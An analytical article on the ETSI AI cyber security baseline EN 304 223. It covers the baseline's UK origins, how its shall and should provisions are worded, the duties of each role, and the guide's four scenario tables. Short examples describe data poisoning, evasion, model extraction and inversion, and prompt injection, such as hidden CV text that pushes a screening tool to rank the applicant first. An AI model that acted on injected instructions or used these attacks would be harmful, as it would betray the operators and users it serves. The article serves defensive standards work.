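# AI security baselines: how scenario-based control tables work and what they guarantee

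## What an AI security baseline is, and how the ETSI one came about

An AI security baseline is a list of minimum security requirements for any organisation that builds or runs an AI system. The main European example is EN 304 223, which the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published in December 2025. ETSI is one of three bodies that the European Union officially recognises as European standards organisations. The standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), contains 72 numbered provisions under 13 principles, covering an AI system from design to disposal. A companion report, ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), gives example controls for each provision in four scenarios, including a chatbot and a fraud-detection model. Both documents developed from a voluntary British code, the UK government's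 *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025).

### Threats, controls and the risk that remains

A threat is anything that could cause harm, such as a criminal who has bought the password to the email account of a small firm's bookkeeper and wants to send customers invoices with new bank details. A control is a measure meant to reduce the risk, such as also requiring a code from the bookkeeper's phone at login. A baseline is the short list of controls the firm requires. For example, the firm might require this second login step on every account and the installation of updates within two weeks on every laptop. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are working. For example, the criminal can still phone the bookkeeper, pose as the bank and ask for the code.

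One provision of the ETSI baseline warns that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" after an organisation has applied its controls. ETSI does not specify the comparison, but it is presumably with ordinary software. The standard also does not set an acceptable level of remaining risk. The organisation that runs the system chooses its controls partly by their cost and by its own "corporate risk tolerance", so two firms can both follow the baseline and accept quite different levels of risk. Developers who cannot resolve a threat must tell the organisation running the system, which must then tell the users.

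### Why AI has a baseline of its own

The British government and ETSI justify a separate document in almost the same words. AI differs from traditional software, they argue, because of data poisoning, "model obfuscation", indirect prompt injection and differences in how organisations manage data. (Neither the Code nor the two ETSI documents define model obfuscation in their glossaries.)

Programmers write the rules of ordinary software, and other programmers can read those rules and repair a faulty line. A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from data, through a training process that adjusts a very large number of numerical parameters, so there is usually no single line to repair. Anyone who can change the data can change the behaviour. A language model also takes in its operator's instructions and a stranger's text as one stream of words, which gives the stranger a way to manipulate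 it that a conventional database or spreadsheet would not. Some provisions reflect these difficulties. ETSI requires developers to supply security patches "where possible", and it warns that poisoned data will probably be discovered only after training, "if at all".

Five attacks recur throughout the two ETSI documents. The baseline's glossary defines only two of them, data poisoning and model inversion; the guide defines the other three.

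In data poisoning, an attacker slips malicious material into a model's training data so that the model performs badly or behaves as the attacker wants. For example, a fraudster might get a batch of stolen-card payments labelled "legitimate" into a bank's training data, and the bank's model would learn to let similar payments through.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input until the model misclassifies it, without changing the model itself. For example, a thief who suspects that large transfers get flagged might split one into a dozen small ones, timed to look like household bills.

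Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is "indirect" when the text is in material the model reads, such as a web page or an attachment. For example, a job applicant could hide an instruction in white text in a CV to make an employer's screening tool rank the applicant first.

Model extraction means copying a model, exactly or approximately, by sending it queries and studying the answers. A competitor could run a hundred thousand sentences through a paid translation service and train an imitation on the translations.

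In model inversion, the attacker also uses a model's answers, but to infer sensitive information about its training data. For example, someone with access to a face-recognition system could adjust an image step by step to maximize the system's confidence score for a particular employee, and end up with a rough likeness of that person.

Much of the baseline is nonetheless ordinary security. Its provisions cover an inventory of assets, access control, a published way for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, and a plan for incidents. ETSI treats AI security as a subset of cybersecurity, and the UK government told organisations to read its AI code as an addendum to a more general code for software. Some critics of the British plan objected that AI needed no new standard. That objection is reasonable for the provisions above, but weaker for those on where training data came from or on logging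 changes to a model's standing instructions, which a general software standard has little reason to include.

### Codes, specifications, standards and reports

These documents look alike and share much of their wording, but they differ in standing. A voluntary code states what a government would like organisations to do. In the UK Code, "shall" marks a requirement only for those who have chosen to follow the Code. ETSI publishes several kinds of document, which its *Understanding standards* distinguishes by purpose and by who approves them.

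| Document | Date | Kind | Who approves it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Code | January 2025 | Voluntary code | UK government | Sets out good practice for organisations that opt in |
| TS 104 223 | April 2025 | Technical specification (TS) | The ETSI committee that drafted it | Technical requirements that users need quickly |
| ETSI guide, TR 104 128 | May 2025 | Technical report (TR) | The ETSI committee that drafted it | Explanation only |
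| ETSI baseline, EN 304 223 | December 2025 | European standard (EN) | Europe's national standards organisations | Requirements that countries take over as national standards |

The last row places an obligation on national standards bodies, not on companies. They had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the ETSI baseline as a national standard and to withdraw any conflicting standard of their own. Estonia acted early. EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the entry in the Estonian catalogue, gives the national version as valid from 31 December 2025 and lists "None" under directives or regulations. A European standard can have a special legal role as a "harmonised standard", which ETSI produces at the European Commission's request to support a particular law, but the EN label alone does not give a standard that role. Following a standard is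 voluntary unless a law or a contract requires it.

The guide is a technical report, which ranks lowest, so its controls are not a checklist that companies must complete. Its opening note on verbs omits "shall", the word that marks a requirement in ETSI's standards. In the baseline, ETSI lists the guide among references that readers may find useful but do not need for conformance. The guide also states that other solutions, or variants of its examples, can satisfy the provisions, so a company could meet the baseline without using any of the example controls.

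### From the 2023 guidelines to the European standard

The ETSI baseline grew out of the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued in November 2023. Nineteen international partners endorsed the guidelines, which were advice aimed mainly at companies that provide AI systems. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) built on them with a draft code of 12 principles and asked for comments between 15 May and 9 August 2024. It planned a voluntary code first, then a global standard based on that code.

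DSIT received 123 responses, about two thirds from organisations, and reported on them in the UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025). Of the 116 respondents who answered the question about the two-part plan, 80% agreed, 11% disagreed and 9% did not know. Respondents chose to reply, so the 80% does not measure opinion across the industry. Some opponents thought a new standard was unnecessary, while others wanted the government to make the requirements compulsory at once. The government kept to its plan and chose ETSI because industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast.

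DSIT also asked in the consultation whether the draft gave enough detail to improve the security of AI systems, and this question did more to shape the eventual design. Of 107 respondents, 45% said it did, 32% said it did not, and the rest did not know. The UK government described the 45% as a majority, although it was less than half. It decided against adding further sub-provisions, partly because it did not want the Code to be prescriptive, and commissioned a separate implementation guide. According to the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), the web page that accompanies the Code, the guide was written by John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the IT company Kainos who also co-leads a widely used industry list of risks in language-model applications. DSIT and NCSC officials reviewed each draft. ETSI's practice of putting general provisions in one document and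 controls for particular scenarios in another goes back to the decision to commission a separate guide.

The consultation also produced a thirteenth principle, on what happens to data and models at the end of their life, and changed one of the roles that carry duties. The draft used the term "data controllers", which has a fixed meaning in data protection law, and DSIT replaced it with "data custodians".

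The finished Code appeared on 31 January 2025, and DSIT took it and the implementation guide to ETSI. On 23 April ETSI (2025) announced the technical specification TS 104 223, and the guide followed in May. From 8 September to 8 December the specification went through the procedure that turns a text into a European standard. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) calls this procedure rigorous and says that the national standards bodies of more than 30 European countries gathered feedback. ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December.

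The consultation changed the text very little. The UK Code and the European standard have the same 13 principles and 72 provisions, in the same order and mostly word for word. ETSI widened the definition of a System Operator, the organisation that deploys an AI system, to include ongoing maintenance. It also added notes on how the baseline's roles correspond to those in the EU's AI Act, and changed "UK consumers" to "consumers". Most other differences are cross-references and small changes of wording. The European procedure gave the requirements a higher standing but left their content almost as DSIT had written it. This matters because few continental organisations took part in the earlier stage. Of the organisations that told DSIT where they were based, 54% were in the UK and 7% elsewhere in Europe.

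The government had promised to update the Code to mirror the ETSI standard. In January 2026 the trade association techUK wrote in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) that it expected this to happen soon. On 19 May 2026 the Code's web page listed no change since January 2025 and still described the update as something the government would do. The delay makes little practical difference to a company that follows the Code, because the two texts are so similar.

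ETSI's own two documents also don't fully match. The December 2025 text of the baseline appears to be current at the end of 2026, while the guide appears to still be in its first version, from May 2025, which refers throughout to the older technical specification. The provision numbers match, so a reader can move between the two, but the wording sometimes differs. For example, the guide quotes the first provision with the words "where necessary", which are absent from the European standard. Neither document seems about to be replaced. In July 2026 the page of the responsible committee, ETSI's *TC SAI*, featured four newer documents on other subjects, such as AI incident reporting. The programme for ETSI's security conference that October included a talk by Scott Cadzow, the committee's chair, under the title ETSI's *EN 304 223* (2026), which presented the existing standard as the baseline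 for AI agents, systems that act on their own.

### What the baseline covers

The ETSI baseline applies to AI models and systems in general, including deep neural networks and generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. It is not meant for academics who create and test systems purely for research and will never deploy them. This narrow exclusion mentions academics but does not address companies' internal prototypes. The European standard does not include the UK Code's table of typical cases, which listed firms that only resell other people's models as unlikely to be in scope.

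Security here means protecting the AI system and its data from attack. Half of the 100 respondents who answered a question about gaps in the draft code wanted more principles or provisions, and many of their suggestions concerned ethics, bias or safety. The UK government rejected those suggestions as outside the Code's purpose and pointed to other teams and laws that deal with these topics.

Misuse falls outside the guide for a similar reason. An outsider who plants text that makes a shop's chatbot reveal customer records is attacking the system, but if a customer gets the same chatbot to write a fraudulent email, the system may be working as built and the victim is someone else. ETSI still expects some overlap and lists seven kinds of measure that could also help against misuse, including human oversight, access control, logging and limits on how often someone can use a model. A cap on requests,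 for example, slows both a rival who is copying a model and a spammer who wants ten thousand fake reviews. It does not stop a person who needs only one convincing email, and ETSI gives no estimate of how much misuse the seven measures would prevent. For generative AI, it has planned a separate technical report, TR 104 159, which ETSI (2026) described as applying the baseline's principles to deepfakes, disinformation and copyright, with more prescriptive specifications where necessary.

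## How a requirement is worded: who must do what, and how firmly

ETSI groups the baseline's 13 principles by phase of an AI system's life: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Each principle has a list of numbered provisions. For example, 5.1.3-2 is the second provision in clause 5.1.3, which covers Principle 3. A further decimal, as in 5.1.3-1.1, marks a sub-provision.

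| Phase | Principle | Provisions | Containing "shall" | Only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Awareness of threats and risks | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Design | 2. Design for security | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Design | 3. Threats and risk management | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Design | 4. Human responsibility | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Development | 5. Assets | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Development | 6. Infrastructure | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Development | 7. Supply chain | 6 | 6 | 0 |
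| Development | 8. Documentation | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Development | 9. Testing and evaluation | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment | 10. Communication with users | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Updates and patches | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitoring | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| End of life | 13. Disposal of data and models | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **72** | **49** | **23** |

Design and development account for 57 of the 72 provisions. Maintenance, the phase in which most systems spend most of their time, has eight, and only three of those are requirements. The actual imbalance is smaller, because some provisions listed under development, such as the one on incident plans, matter mostly once a system is running.

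A single numbered provision can contain several duties. Provision 5.2.2-3 requires Developers to create dedicated environments for development, to separate them with technical controls, and to keep non-public training data out of all other environments. A Developer must do all three to meet the provision.

### Roles, and how duties pass between them

Almost all the duties fall on three roles. Developers create or adapt an AI model or system, System Operators deploy or maintain it, and Data Custodians control the permissions, integrity and policies for its data. An organisation's roles depend on what it does, so it can hold several. A bank that trains a fraud model on its own payment records and then runs it has the duties of all three.

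Several organisations can also share a role. If a shop pays an IT contractor to install a chatbot, both are System Operators, because ETSI's definition includes businesses that deploy AI for others under contract. The baseline does not divide the operator's duties between the two, so they have to do that in their contract. Three provisions assign a duty to Developers "and/or" System Operators, without specifying which must act.

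The boundary of the Developer role matters because Developers have many duties that nobody else has. In its *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025), DSIT explained that it had widened the definition from creating AI to creating or adapting it, to reflect the open-source market. A firm that downloads an open-access model and retrains it on its own documents is therefore a Developer. ETSI does not define "adapting", so it is unclear whether a shop that only writes its chatbot's standing instructions is also a Developer and must keep an audit trail of the system's design.

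Respondents disagreed about the roles more than about any of the principles. Of 109 respondents, 62% supported the proposed set of roles and 29% opposed it, while no principle drew more than 9% opposition. The most common request was for more roles, and DSIT added "affected entities" to cover people and technologies that AI affects even though they do not use it. However, ETSI describes Affected Entities as those "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output. Read literally, this excludes a loan applicant whom a bank clerk rejects on a model's advice, because the decision affects the applicant directly even though they do not use the model. ETSI probably did not intend this. The wording has little practical effect, because only one provision mentions Affected Entities, and it only recommends supporting them after a security incident.

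End-users, the employees and consumers who use the AI, mostly receive information and protection. DSIT's *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI*, which contained the 2024 draft, stated that End-users were "not expected or required to implement this Code". The final texts omit that sentence, and provision 5.2.1-4 includes End-users among those who "shall" protect sensitive data. An employer can impose that duty on its staff, but it is hard to see how anyone would assess a consumer's conformity.

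Most principles begin with a line naming the roles they mainly apply to, but this line doesn't reliably show who has duties, so a company has to read each provision to find its own. The line for Principle 7, on the supply chain, names Data Custodians, but none of the six provisions below it mentions them. The line for Principle 2 omits them, although provision 5.1.2-5 gives them their own duty to ensure that a system's intended use suits the sensitivity of its training data.

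Provision 5.1.3-2 requires Developers to warn System Operators about threats the Developers cannot resolve, and System Operators to pass the warnings on to End-users. For example, text hidden in an email might make an assistant forward private messages. System Operators would include this threat in their own threat modelling, which means working out how someone might attack a system. ETSI only recommends that the warning describe the risk, its possible impact and what to do about it, so a one-line notice would meet the requirement. A fuller notice would help users more, but it would also help attackers, and the provision does not address that conflict.

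Security patches take the same route, from Developer to System Operator to End-user. Developers must keep an audit trail of their design, but they only "should" make it available to System Operators and Data Custodians. DSIT chose the weaker verb because of the "potential complexities" some Developers might face. A System Operator may therefore have to analyse the threats to a system without having seen how it was designed.

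System Operators have to tell Developers much less than Developers have to tell them. No provision requires a System Operator that discovers an attack to tell the Developer, who is often the only party able to correct the model. Developers must publish a policy for receiving vulnerability reports, so the operator at least has somewhere to send one.

### Requirements and recommendations

ETSI's drafting rules (2021) reserve "shall" for requirements "from which no deviation is permitted" and use "should" for a course of action that is preferred but not necessarily required. In *Writing World Class Standards*, its handbook for people who draft its standards, ETSI is a little stricter about "should" and expects users to follow a recommendation unless they have a strong reason not to. But nothing in the baseline requires a company to record that reason. DSIT expected organisations adhering to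 the UK Code to meet "at least" all the "shall" provisions.

Conformity therefore depends on the 49 provisions that contain a "shall". Four of them also contain a "should", so only part of each is binding. Under 5.1.2-7, for example, a company that works with an external provider must carry out due diligence on it, but ETSI only recommends that the company ensure the provider follows the baseline.

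Of the 23 recommendations, 11 are among the 15 provisions on human responsibility, testing and monitoring, which make up about a fifth of all provisions. The supply chain provisions include no recommendations.

The single requirement on human responsibility, 5.1.4-3, is also conditional. Where human oversight "is a risk control", the company must build and maintain technical measures to support it. A company that does not rely on human oversight to control risk has no binding duty under this principle. It could let a model block customers' accounts with nobody checking and still conform, if it met the other requirements. DSIT rewrote this principle after some respondents misunderstood its purpose and others objected to the burden.

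For monitoring, System Operators must log what the system and its users do, but analysing the logs is only a "should". Unread logs would still help investigators after a breach, but they would not help anyone notice it. Similarly, testing is compulsory, but using independent testers is only recommended.

After the consultation, some provisions became firmer and others weaker. DSIT announced that four provisions had gone from "should" to "shall". Three did change, one on cryptographic hashes and two on the guidance that End-users receive. The fourth, 5.1.3-4 on continuous monitoring and review of infrastructure, still says "should" in the UK Code, and ETSI kept that wording in the European standard. DSIT may have changed its mind or made an error. If the fourth provision had also changed, there would be 50 requirements.

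The draft required organisations to ensure they could restore a "known good state", meaning a version of the system from before an attack. This is now only a recommendation, although System Operators must still have a recovery plan and test it. The change could matter for AI. For example, a bank that finds poisoned records in its training data needs to return to an earlier, clean model, and a recovery plan is of limited use if nobody kept that model.

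The European standard also dropped a set of binding references. In the April 2025 specification, ETSI listed 21 outside documents as "necessary for the application" of the text, including the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001 and guidance from companies such as Google and OpenAI. In the December version, these documents are only background reading. Companies no longer have to work out how to conform to 21 very different documents, but when provision 5.2.3-1 requires "secure software supply chain processes", no binding text specifies what those processes are.

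### Documents, technical acts and outcomes

A "shall" requirement is mandatory, but what it requires can be quite easy. About 30 of the 49 requirements call for a document, a procedure or a notice, about a dozen for a specific technical act, and about half a dozen for an outcome. This sorting is rough because some provisions fit two categories.

Provision 5.2.1-1, which is typical of the largest group, requires Developers, Data Custodians and System Operators to keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets, including how those assets depend on one another. A hospital would list its diagnostic model, the scans used to train it, the software libraries it needs and the patient database it reads. An assessor can ask for the list and compare it with what is on the hospital's servers. If someone reports that a public dataset is poisoned, the hospital can use the inventory to find out in minutes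 whether it used that dataset. The inventory does not stop an attack, and it may include a poisoned set of scans, correctly labelled.

Provision 5.2.4-1.2 requires Developers to release cryptographic hashes for any model components they make available to others. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing even one character of the file gives a completely different string. The recipient computes the hash of the downloaded file and compares it with the published one. If they match, the file is almost certainly the one the Developer hashed.

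An assessor can check this requirement in a few minutes, but a matching hash shows only that nobody altered the file after the Developer hashed it, not that the model was sound before then. The hash also gives no protection if an intruder replaces both it and the file on the Developer's website. A digital signature would protect better against such a swap, because only the holder of a secret key can produce one. The draft provision mentioned "cryptographic hashes or signatures", but the final one mentions only hashes.

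Provision 5.1.2-2 sets the boldest outcome. Developers and System Operators must ensure that AI systems are "designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks", as well as unexpected inputs and system failure. This comes closer than any other provision to what a buyer wants to know. DSIT added it after the consultation, using wording that a few respondents had suggested.

But the provision does not specify which attacks a system must withstand, how skilled the attacker is, how many attempts the attacker gets, or how often an attack may succeed. Suppose each prompt injection attempt against a chatbot has an independent 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. One assessor might pass this chatbot because it resists 99% of attempts, while another might fail it because an attacker who tries 100 times would probably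 succeed at least once.

On the strictest reading, a system must withstand every attack, and probably no language model would conform. ETSI almost certainly doesn't mean this, because it warns in provision 5.1.3-4 that risk will remain "despite the application of controls". (ETSI's drafting rules list "will" under "Inevitability".) On the loosest reading, "designed to withstand" describes an intention, and any system with some defence built in would pass. A sensible standard lies between these readings, but the provision doesn't define it, so assessors have to look elsewhere.

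ETSI's own handbook advises drafters to specify what an implementation should achieve and leave companies free to decide how. It also says every requirement should have a single interpretation and be testable, at least in principle. Provision 5.1.2-2 specifies a result but is too vague to test as it stands. The provision on hashes is easy to test, but it prescribes a method and achieves only a small part of the intended result. This trade-off is hard to avoid for AI, because a requirement to withstand attacks also covers techniques invented later, while a list of specific defences would need revising.

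### Qualifiers and risk tolerance

None of the 72 provisions sets a numerical limit, and many contain a phrase that adjusts the duty to circumstances. Some of these phrases are reasonable, such as the "where possible" in the duty to supply security patches, because retraining a large model may take months and may not remove the weakness. Another provision requires contingency plans for when no update is available, so a Developer who cannot patch still has to do something, although the Developer judges what is possible.

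"Proportionate" is looser. Under 5.2.1-4.2, Developers must put proportionate protections in place where training data or model weights could be confidential. ETSI does not state what the protections should be proportionate to, though the value of the data and weights and the likely attackers are the obvious candidates. The word allows for different protections for a hobbyist's image classifier and a model that cost a hundred million euros to train, but an assessor can't use it to settle a dispute about a case in the middle.

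Elsewhere, DSIT removed all fixed time periods so that the provisions would not be "overly prescriptive". The 2024 draft required organisations to review their AI security training "at least every six months". The final provision requires regular review, "such as if new substantial AI-related security threats emerge". ETSI's handbook, by contrast, recommends measurable limits. It gives the example of a device that must respond "immediately", which it calls untestable, and replaces the word with "within 30ms".

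Provision 5.1.3-1.3 affects security more than any of these phrases. It lets System Operators weigh cost and their own risk tolerance when they choose controls, so a company can decide how strong its defences against a known threat will be. The company cannot skip other requirements because they are expensive, and must still keep the inventory and publish the vulnerability policy.

The argument for this flexibility is that the baseline covers a wide range of organisations and systems. An annual test by outside specialists would be a minor expense for a bank but could cost a two-person firm more than its recipe chatbot earns. A limit on successful evasion that makes sense for a fraud model might be meaningless for a translation service. If ETSI had set one level for everybody, it would probably have had to set it low or see small firms ignore the standard. Respondents did worry about cost.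 Of 65 organisations that answered DSIT's question about financial and other effects, 62% expected some, but very few supplied figures, so there is little evidence that stricter wording would have been unaffordable.

The main objection is that two companies can both conform and still have very different protections. For example, two insurers might use assistants that read customers' emails and can open customers' files. Both identify indirect prompt injection as a threat. One adds a filter that catches common attack phrases. The other also removes the assistant's access to medical records and has an employee approve every payment. Both have applied controls in line with their risk tolerance, so a customer who learns only that both conform can't tell which has the stronger controls.

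The risk a company tolerates may also fall partly on other people. Suppose attacks on a retailer's chatbot would cause €100,000 of damage in an average year, €40,000 of it to the retailer and €60,000 to customers whose details leak. A control that prevents 90% of the damage costs €60,000 a year. It would save the retailer only €36,000, so the retailer would lose money by buying it, even though the retailer and its customers together would save €90,000. Data protection law may shift some of the customers' losses to the retailer through fines or compensation, but provision 5.1.3-1.3 does not require the retailer to count those losses. The retailer must do something about the threat, but a cheap filter may be enough.

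The flexibility seems justified for the choice of controls, since systems differ. It is harder to defend for something like the review of training material, where a six-month interval would have been little burden even for a small firm. ETSI could also have kept the flexibility and still made companies comparable. Its drafting rules let a standard require suppliers to state a value without setting that value, as long as the standard specifies how to measure it. The baseline could have required each Developer to publish how often a defined set of attacks succeeds against its system, with no maximum. Because it does not, a buyer who wants that figure has to ask the supplier for it and agree on how to measure it.

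## How the scenario tables turn a requirement into controls

The scenario tables exist because respondents to DSIT's consultation wanted more detail than DSIT was willing to put in the UK Code. According to the UK government, even among respondents who called the draft detailed enough and explained their answer, the most common request was for more detail, including sub-provisions and implementation guidance. DSIT put that detail in the separate guide, intended particularly for small and medium-sized firms. The guide, rather than the Code, also covers some exceptions, such as which Developer requirements might not suit open-source models.

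### What an entry contains

The ETSI guide has an entry for each of the 72 provisions, and nearly all have the same five parts. The entry for provision 5.1.2-3, which requires Developers to keep an audit trail, is typical.

ETSI first quotes the provision, which requires the audit trail to cover how the system operates and how its models, datasets and prompts change over time. It then briefly describes the related threats and risks. Without a trail, people can make untraceable changes, which makes it harder to investigate incidents and show compliance with the law. Third, ETSI gives a general example of a measure, in this case software that automatically logs training runs and changes to datasets, prompts and parameters. For critical systems with compliance obligations, it adds storage that accepts new records but prevents changes to old ones, so that an employee who tampers with a dataset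 cannot also erase the evidence.

The fourth part applies the measure to each of the four scenarios, usually in one to three sentences. The entry ends with references, which in this case include guidance from the NCSC and Singapore's Cyber Security Agency. Some provisions have two or three example measures, each with its own four scenario paragraphs. For instance, the entry on protecting an API (application programming interface, through which one program sends requests to another) covers limits on the number of requests, software that looks for suspicious patterns of use, and a gateway that checks and records all traffic.

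These entries are most useful where a provision is vague about a fairly ordinary task. Provision 5.2.3-1, for example, doesn't define "secure software supply chain processes". ETSI suggests an inventory of software components and regular scans for known vulnerabilities. For the chatbot, it also suggests deadlines for fixing what the scans find: 48 hours for critical vulnerabilities, 14 days for moderate and 30 days for low-risk. A company could copy these deadlines into its own policy.

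The guide is less helpful for provision 5.1.2-2, which requires systems to withstand adversarial attacks. ETSI recommends identifying the likely threats, choosing standard controls for them and writing test cases to check that each control works. This procedure is sensible, but it doesn't define what counts as a pass either.

### The British and European layouts

Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* presents the provisions in a table, with a row for each provision and columns for the provision, related threats, example measures and references. ETSI turned each row into a numbered clause with sub-headings, so an audit trail points to row 2.3 in the British guide and clause 6.2.4 in the European one. The table is easier to scan because the threat is next to the control, but the clauses are easier to cite in a contract or an audit report.

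ETSI also made the text less specific to the UK. Sotiropoulos addressed the reader as "you" and often referred to the NCSC and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. ETSI dropped the "you" and in many places replaced the two bodies with "national guidelines". The new wording suits readers outside the UK but doesn't specify which guidelines to read. ETSI cut some legal detail too. For the provision on whether a system's use suits the sensitivity of its training data, Sotiropoulos directed the fraud-detection company to Article 22 of the UK's data protection regulation, on automated decisions, and noted that the model provider did not need to consider it. ETSI mentions only the regulation's implications for automated fraud detection.

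ETSI also added material, including a paragraph on hazards in product safety law and an annex that matches the 13 principles to other ETSI publications, but it changed the examples little.

### The four scenarios

In the Chatbot App scenario, an organisation builds a chatbot on an outside provider's publicly available language model, which it accesses through an API. ETSI gives four variants: a large enterprise that automates routine customer service, a small shop that recommends products and tracks orders, a hospital that gives general health advice and schedules appointments, and a local council that handles planning applications.

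In the ML (machine learning) Fraud Detection scenario, a mid-size software company takes an open-access model that sorts items into categories, trains it further, and hosts it as a system for spotting fraudulent payments. The description is longer and more legalistic than the others. ETSI specifies that the system uses only transaction data and does not judge anyone's social behaviour, to keep the example clear of the EU AI Act's ban on certain kinds of social scoring.

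The LLM (large language model) Provider is a technology company that develops a new model for text, audio and images and sells access to it through an API. ETSI calls this scenario "LLM Platform" in most entries.

The Open-Access LLM scenario is about a small organisation, and its three variants have less in common. In the first, an organisation develops a model for legal and contract work, plans to let anyone download it and earns money from support agreements. In the second, a law firm combines an open-access model with its own confidential casework to find relevant precedents. In the third, a rural development organisation advises farmers on crops and pests. Most of the entries fit the first variant best, because they mention release notes, public repositories and community contributors, which a law firm with a private research tool would not have.

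The scenarios differ in the kind of model, who trained it, who can access it and how large the organisation is. When ETSI recommends different controls in two scenarios, it is therefore hard to tell which of these differences is the reason. For example, the open-access organisation is always small, so a large company that publishes its model's weights has to work out whether a lighter control reflects the team's small size or the public release.

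The scenarios also expand as the guide goes on. The chatbot gains a version for hiring staff, a feature that summarises uploaded documents and the ability to order office supplies. The fraud model starts to learn continuously from new transactions in some markets. These additions let ETSI illustrate more threats, but a company whose chatbot only answers questions about opening hours has to skip a fair amount of the text.

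### The audit trail in each scenario

For provision 5.1.2-3, ETSI recommends roughly the following records:

| Scenario | What to record | How |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot App | Every change to the chatbot's standing instructions and other prompts; any data used to train the provider's model further; which documents the chatbot retrieved before answering | Version control, logs and dated copies of smaller document collections |
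| ML Fraud Detection | Every version of the model and the datasets, and which data trained or tested the system | A platform for managing machine-learning work, plus tools for managing data |
| LLM Platform | Same as fraud detection | Same as fraud detection |
| Open-Access LLM | Versions of the datasets and of the model's configuration | Open-source tools within the team's normal workflow |

The chatbot's records differ most because its builder didn't train the model, so it has no training run to log and can log only what it controls. If a shop's chatbot starts promising refunds the shop doesn't offer, the shop can use these records to check whether someone edited the instructions the day before or whether the chatbot retrieved an outdated refund policy. If neither happened, the provider may have changed the model, but the records in this entry would not show that.

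ETSI apparently regards an organisation that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model as a Developer, because it gives the chatbot's builder a way to meet Provision 5.1.2-3, which applies only to Developers. The scenario describes an organisation that develops its own application, so it does not settle whether a shop that only writes a few lines of instructions for a ready-made chatbot is also a Developer.

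The other paragraphs fit their scenarios less closely. ETSI tells the fraud-detection company to track changes to its prompts, although a model that classifies transactions would not normally have any. For the model provider, ETSI only refers to the fraud-detection paragraph. In a later entry on documenting the system's design, ETSI also asks the provider to record all its fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular tasks.

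### Cross-references and lighter versions

Principles 2 and 6, on design and infrastructure, have 15 provisions between them. For these, ETSI gives 19 example measures and therefore 76 scenario paragraphs, which fall into four groups:

| Scenario | Own text | Reference to another scenario, with additions | Reference only | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot App | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ML Fraud Detection | 17 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
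| LLM Platform | 9 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Open-Access LLM | 12 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | **57** | **7** | **9** | **3** |

Three quarters of the paragraphs have their own text rather than a reference to an earlier paragraph. The chatbot has its own text most often, partly because it always comes first and has no earlier paragraph to refer to. More surprisingly, the model provider has its own text for fewer than half of the measures, even though many other companies may build on its model and a weakness there could affect all of them. For access control, for example, ETSI refers the provider to the paragraph for the fraud-detection company, which lets data scientists access the training data and engineers tune the model.

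The count is also slightly too high, because a paragraph can have its own text without adding anything. For example, ETSI tells both the chatbot's builder and the fraud-detection company to ask outside suppliers for evidence that they follow the baseline. The entry on telling users what happens to their data, which is outside the sample, has identical paragraphs for fraud detection and the model provider.

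Cross-references do little harm when the task is the same, such as writing a policy for vulnerability reports. They are more awkward when they form a chain. To find out how to vet outside components, a model provider has to start at its own paragraph, follow a reference to the fraud-detection paragraph, and then follow another to the chatbot paragraph.

ETSI often gives the small open-access team a lighter version of a control. The team's staff train themselves instead of attending a programme. The team asks suppliers to fill in a simple checklist, and it invites volunteers from the open-source community to attack the model and report weaknesses. The clearest example is in Provision 5.1.2-1, which requires an organisation to assess needs and risks before it decides to create an AI system. One of the provision's three measures is to make such assessments part of a formal risk management framework.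 ETSI declares this measure not applicable to the open-access team "due to the size of the team". Instead, the team describes on a wiki page how it assesses risks.

The team still has to meet the provision itself, including the duty to document security risks and plans to reduce them. ETSI has only dropped one way of doing so, which seems reasonable for a handful of people. But ETSI does not treat small organisations consistently. The Chatbot App scenario includes a small shop, and under the same measure the chatbot's builder has to implement the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The mid-size fraud-detection company only has to consider whether that framework would help. Taken literally, this means a shop with a product chatbot needs more formal risk management than a company that sells fraud detection.

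A team's size is also a poor guide to risk. Three people can release a legal model that hundreds of firms download, and a flaw in it would reach all of them. A small team has good reason to keep its paperwork short, but its controls should depend on how much damage the model could do.

In seven places, the ETSI guide marks a measure as not applicable to a scenario. Three of these exemptions are based on the small size of the open-access team. The other four are based on the technology or on what the organisation supplies, which is a stronger reason. For example, the chatbot's builder does not have to publish hashes of model components, presumably because it does not supply any to others.

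Three further paragraphs describe an organisation that takes no action. In one, on the recommendation to watch for changes in a system's behaviour over time, ETSI has the chatbot's builder do nothing because users' prompts do not train the model. This rules out one cause of change, but the outside provider could still update the model and change the chatbot's behaviour. ETSI suggests testing the chatbot after a major model upgrade and tracking how often users need a human to step in, but it does so elsewhere in the guide, so a reader who consults only this entry would miss both suggestions.

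### Where the threats come from

Near the start of the guide, ETSI lists common threats, including poisoning, model extraction, leaks of personal data and prompt injection. It refers readers to three outside catalogues for complete lists.

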